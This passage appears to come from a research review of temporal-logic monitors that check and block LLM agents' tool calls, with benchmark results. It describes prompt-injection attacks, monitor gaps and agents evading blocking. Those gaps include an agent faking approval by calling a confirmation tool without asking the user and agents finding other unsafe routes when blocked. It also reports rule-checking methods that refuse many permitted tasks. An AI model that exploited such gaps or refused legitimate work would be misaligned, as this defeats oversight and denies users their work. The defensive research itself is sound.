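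Temporal formulas can also distinguish between runs that give the same answer. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compares two runs of an agent that answers a question about a code base. In the first, the agent searches the code and reads a file before answering. In the second, it gives the same answer from memory, without calling any tool. The specification requires the agent to search before answering, call *read_file*, and name only things that appear in some tool result. The first run satisfies all three rules and the second violates all three. This matters because if somebody has renamed a function since the model was trained, an answer from memory that uses the old name is wrong, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone.

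### Where the labels come from

Tool calls carry data, so a rule has to link a refund to the approval for that same refund, which takes a monitor that can store values. The labels also vary in how much interpretation they need:

| Atom | How a program can evaluate it |
|---|---|
| the agent calls *refund* | read the tool's name in the log |
| the refund is at most $42 | compare a number in the call |
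| the call is destructive | look for words such as "delete" in the tool's name |
| the user has approved the refund | search the conversation for phrases, or ask a language model |
| the tool results support the answer | compare strings, or ask a language model |

Keyword matching causes errors. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) used keywords to sort tools into classes such as payments and deletions. This method classified 47 of 54 tool names exactly as a person had. An early version looked for "ack", as in "acknowledge", to identify approvals, so it wrongly classified tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the monitor's detection rate for successful attacks from 61.6% to 70.1%.

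The last atom in the table is harder to evaluate. Elkoussy and Perez approximated it by extracting every identifier, file path and number from an answer and checking whether each one appeared in a tool result. They applied this check to 1,917 runs in which three models had to locate function and class definitions in 16 Python projects. With an ordinary prompt, about half of the two larger models' answers were correct, but all of those correct answers failed the check. A prompt that demanded answers from evidence alone raised the pass rate, mostly because the models refused to answer, and a response with no identifiers, paths or numbers passes automatically.

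A language model also read each trace and judged whether it supported every claim in the answer. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the string check accepted 20.9%. They agreed on 77.6% of traces, but at those acceptance rates they would agree on 75.4% by chance. Elkoussy and Perez infer that the judge treats passing the string check as necessary but not sufficient. If passing were necessary, every answer the judge accepted would also have passed the check, but their figures imply that only about 38% did.

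Neither method is known to be right. A string check can reject a supported answer because it gives a full path where the tool listed only the file name. It can also accept a false statement whose names all appear in the tool's results.

### One specification for measuring, blocking and training

AgentLTL is the specification language that Elkoussy and Perez designed for these rules. It has the operators of LTLf and adds "for all" and "there exists" over finite lists taken from the trace, such as all files the agent has read. Many of its atoms describe several calls at once:

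| Atom | True when |
|---|---|
| Called(t) | the trace contains a call to tool t |
| CalledWith(t, a) | some call to t has the arguments a |
| CalledN(t, n, =) | the trace contains exactly n calls to t |
| Before(s, t) | both occur, and the first call to s precedes the first call to t |
| InOrder(t₁, …, tₖ) | calls to these tools occur in this order, possibly with others in between |
| BranchCalled(s, t) | the agent calls s and never calls t |

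The paper's appendix defines such atoms over the whole trace, whatever the current position. Read literally, this definition means that F and G have almost no effect. For example, G(Called(search) → F Called(cite)) would be true even if the agent cited first and searched afterwards. The program may work differently, and the benchmark avoids the problem because its constraints express order through Before and InOrder.

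Each constraint has a weight, and the compliance score is

1 − (total weight of violated constraints ÷ total weight of all constraints)

An InOrder constraint has a weight of 4. In one example task, the weights add up to 46.5, so an agent that violates only one InOrder constraint still scores 0.91.

The benchmark has 12 kinds of procedure that take between 2 and 50 calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like *tool_a*, so a model can't guess the procedure from them. A program carries out each task correctly to produce a reference trace and derives the constraints from it. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings:

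| Model | Whole order correct | Answer correct | Compliance | With warnings | With forced stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 11% | 33% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 51% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69% | 43% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 99% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 94% | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
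| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 83% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The first three columns of figures come from runs without blocking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually got the answer right while breaking the prescribed order, and Qwen3-Next-80B complied far more often than it answered correctly. Some agents broke the order by sending several calls at once. This is harmless if the calls don't depend on each other, but it still violates a constraint derived from a single reference trace.

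With warnings, the program refuses a call that violates a constraint and explains why, but allows the call if the agent immediately repeats it. Average compliance rose from 0.76 to 0.85, and five of the seven models improved. Part of this gain is automatic, since a refused call never takes place. The share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. With forced stops, the program ends the run after three violations of the same constraint. Average compliance was then 0.75, slightly lower than without blocking.

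It isn't clear which calls the program blocked. By the paper's definition, it can block a call only if no continuation could still satisfy the constraint. This should never happen with InOrder and CalledWith constraints, because the agent could always make the missing calls later. Yet these two types account for most of the recorded interventions, more than 120,000 in total. The program therefore seems to apply a stricter rule, perhaps blocking any call that departs from the reference trace. If so, the warnings guided agents along a known solution, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

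Elkoussy and Perez then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 short examples. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from answer correctness, and a quarter from similarity to the reference trace.

| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained procedures, new numbers (83) | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
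| two procedures left out of training (39) | 0.63 | 0.80 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| trained procedures, new tool names (39) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| full benchmark (360) | 0.56 | 0.78 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

Task success clearly improved, including on unfamiliar procedures. But training also directly rewarded correct answers and imitation of the reference trace, and every run used all three reward terms. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding compliance.

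The tests also scored the same six kinds of constraint that were rewarded in training. Only the tasks and tool names were new, so the tests can't show whether the model would follow a kind of constraint that its training had never rewarded.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues used temporal formulas only as independent monitors, on runs that other researchers had recorded. They wrote the formulas in metric first-order temporal logic, which can express conditions on earlier events in the trace, data such as a payee's name, and time limits such as "within the last 24 hours". One dataset, AgentDojo, tests whether text planted in emails or web pages can divert an agent from its task. Another, STAC, contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful action.

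The monitor had five general rules of the same form. For deletions, the rule is

G ∀a (*destructive*(a) → O *approved*(a))

where O is again "once". The other four rules require an earlier approval for disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out, and operating or configuring a device.

| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
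| ordinary AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

STAC has no ordinary runs, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. Three separately implemented monitors flagged the same 347 chains, which makes a programming error unlikely but doesn't show that the rules are good.

The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so the right-hand side of each rule is never true and the monitor flags every deletion, payment or other risky call. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a plain list of risky tools would give the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work is largely payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs.

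In AgentDojo, the user can't approve any actions because they send only one message, at the start. In STAC, 1.2% of chains contain an explicit approval. The policy in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, requires confirmation before changes, and 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before a change, but τ-bench doesn't label attacks. Neither AgentDojo nor STAC has timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could test time limits only on logs they wrote themselves. They propose that future datasets record twelve fields for each event, including the time, an approval number and the system's state before and after.

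One banking rule did use history. It flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared in the account data the agent has looked up. On GPT-4o, compared with flagging every unapproved payment, this reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0% and false alarms from 44% to 24%, although the false-alarm rates come from only 25 ordinary runs, where alarms fell from 11 to 6. Pooling more models gave 700 ordinary banking runs, in which the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. This was reported as highly significant, but a narrower rule can't add alarms. The better argument for the rule is that it removed 45% of the false alarms on GPT-4o and only 12% of the detections. The rule depends on the log being reliable, and outsiders may have written some of the text in it.

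### Stopping a call before it happens

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), classifies checks by whether they run before, during or after execution. The replay by Kekatos and colleagues belongs to the last group, and AgentLTL can work both during and after a run. The survey describes runtime monitoring as the most mature way of enforcing rules, but reports that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

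Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, aims at a guarantee for the whole trace. One of its rules for a shop is that before the agent looks up an order, it must have identified the user, and the order must belong to that user. Each tool call goes through three steps:

1. The language model proposes a call.
2. The program adds it to the trace and asks an SMT solver whether any continuation could still satisfy the specification.
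3. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the program discards it and the model tries again.

The program can go back to the start of the call and steer the model away from the same choice if the model's token probabilities are available. With commercial models, it has to prompt again from the beginning.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call the program allows keeps a compliant trace compliant, and that every run that ends normally satisfies the specification. If the agent tries to stop before everything required has happened, the run ends with an error. The guarantee covers the specification as written and assumes that the tools report their state correctly.

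They tested Agent-C on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench. "Completed" means that the agent finished the task without breaking a rule:

| Model and tasks | Followed all rules, without Agent-C | Completed, without Agent-C | Completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
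| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in every run. The proof implies this result, so it confirms that the software works but not that the rules were right. The increase in completed tasks is hard to interpret, because a run without Agent-C that reached the right result but broke a rule counts as a failure. The table does show that enforcing the rules didn't leave the agents stuck. With Qwen3-32B, the average time per task rose 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds.

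Temporal monitors are weak at checking whether the user has approved a change. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, *action_confirmed*, to record that the user has agreed. The formula can then require the agent to call this tool before making a change, but an agent that calls it without asking the user also satisfies the formula.

### Contracts between agent and environment

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) splits each specification into two LTLf formulas. The assumption describes what the environment must provide, such as valid authorisation data, and the guarantee describes what the agent must do, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. If the assumption fails, the monitor does not count a broken guarantee against the agent. This could reward an agent for making the assumption false, like the robot that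 blocks its own door. During live use, however, the monitor also stops events that would permanently violate an assumption.

ContrAgent reads all its atoms from the log by fixed rules and updates the formulas by progression, without using a solver or language model. For safety guarantees, the live monitor and a later replay provably agree, provided that the proof's assumption holds. A requirement such as "a confirmation eventually follows every refund" can fail only when the session ends, so the program reminds the agent of any such requirements that are still unmet.

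The live test used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 customer-service tasks from the benchmark SOPBench, some of which the written procedure forbids:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| a second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| temporal contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

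The contracts and the benchmark's labels come from the same published procedures, so the high blocking rate is unsurprising. The contracts also hardly interfered with permitted tasks, whereas the other two methods refused many of them, and this difference is more informative than the blocking rate. With a weaker model, the contracts still blocked 98%, but the task completion rate fell to 68%. The system derives from software by Sponsio Labs, which employs two of the three authors, and no independent group has reported a replication.

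Another of their results conflicts with the replay study. R-Judge contains 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. Xiao and colleagues detected 87% of the unsafe records, and their reported precision implies false alarms on about 3% of the safe ones. On the same records, Kekatos and colleagues detected 23.6% with 16.3% false alarms. They explained that most of the harm lies in the content of the text.

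The two groups used very different rules. Kekatos and colleagues fixed five general rules in advance, based on types of action. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, with atoms that can search the text of messages and results for patterns. They report no separate test set, so the 87% may partly reflect how well the contracts fit this dataset. Their AgentDojo test has a similar problem. The contracts cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1% with almost no loss of performance on ordinary tasks, but part of each task's list of legitimate recipients came from the benchmark's reference solution.

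In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a risk that neither Agent-C nor ContrAgent encountered. In one study on τ-bench, the safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other ways to act unsafely. In most settings, fewer than one task in 20 ended with a correct result and no violation. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty grade, so the downsides of blocking are still an open question.

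Writing the rules correctly is also difficult. The survey cites a benchmark on which only 25–34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C's rules for the shop tasks, the results matched those with handwritten rules, but the test covered only one well-documented policy and one small model.

### Which requirements suit a temporal monitor?

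Temporal monitors work well for rules about order, authorisation, required checks and limits on amounts or numbers of calls, because a program can read the relevant facts from a complete log. But a single compliance figure can mislead. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with three customer-service domains, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but Xiao and colleagues found no task on which all four attempts also followed every rule. Nearly all the successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids sending the user text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts rises from 0% to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. Other violations are harder to dismiss. For example, in 46% of successful runs, o4-mini acted on a telecom account before looking up its data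 usage.

An agent can comply with a temporal specification and still give wrong answers. Qwen3-Next-80B, for example, had a compliance of 0.87 but answered 43% of questions correctly. Honesty is even harder to check. If an agent must read three inspection reports before writing a summary, a monitor can confirm that it opened all three first. But the sequence of calls would still meet the requirement if the summary left out the one failed inspection.

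A person or another model has to judge an atom such as "the summary is faithful", and the formula can't be more accurate than that judge. The formula can still require the judgement to be made before the agent sends the summary.
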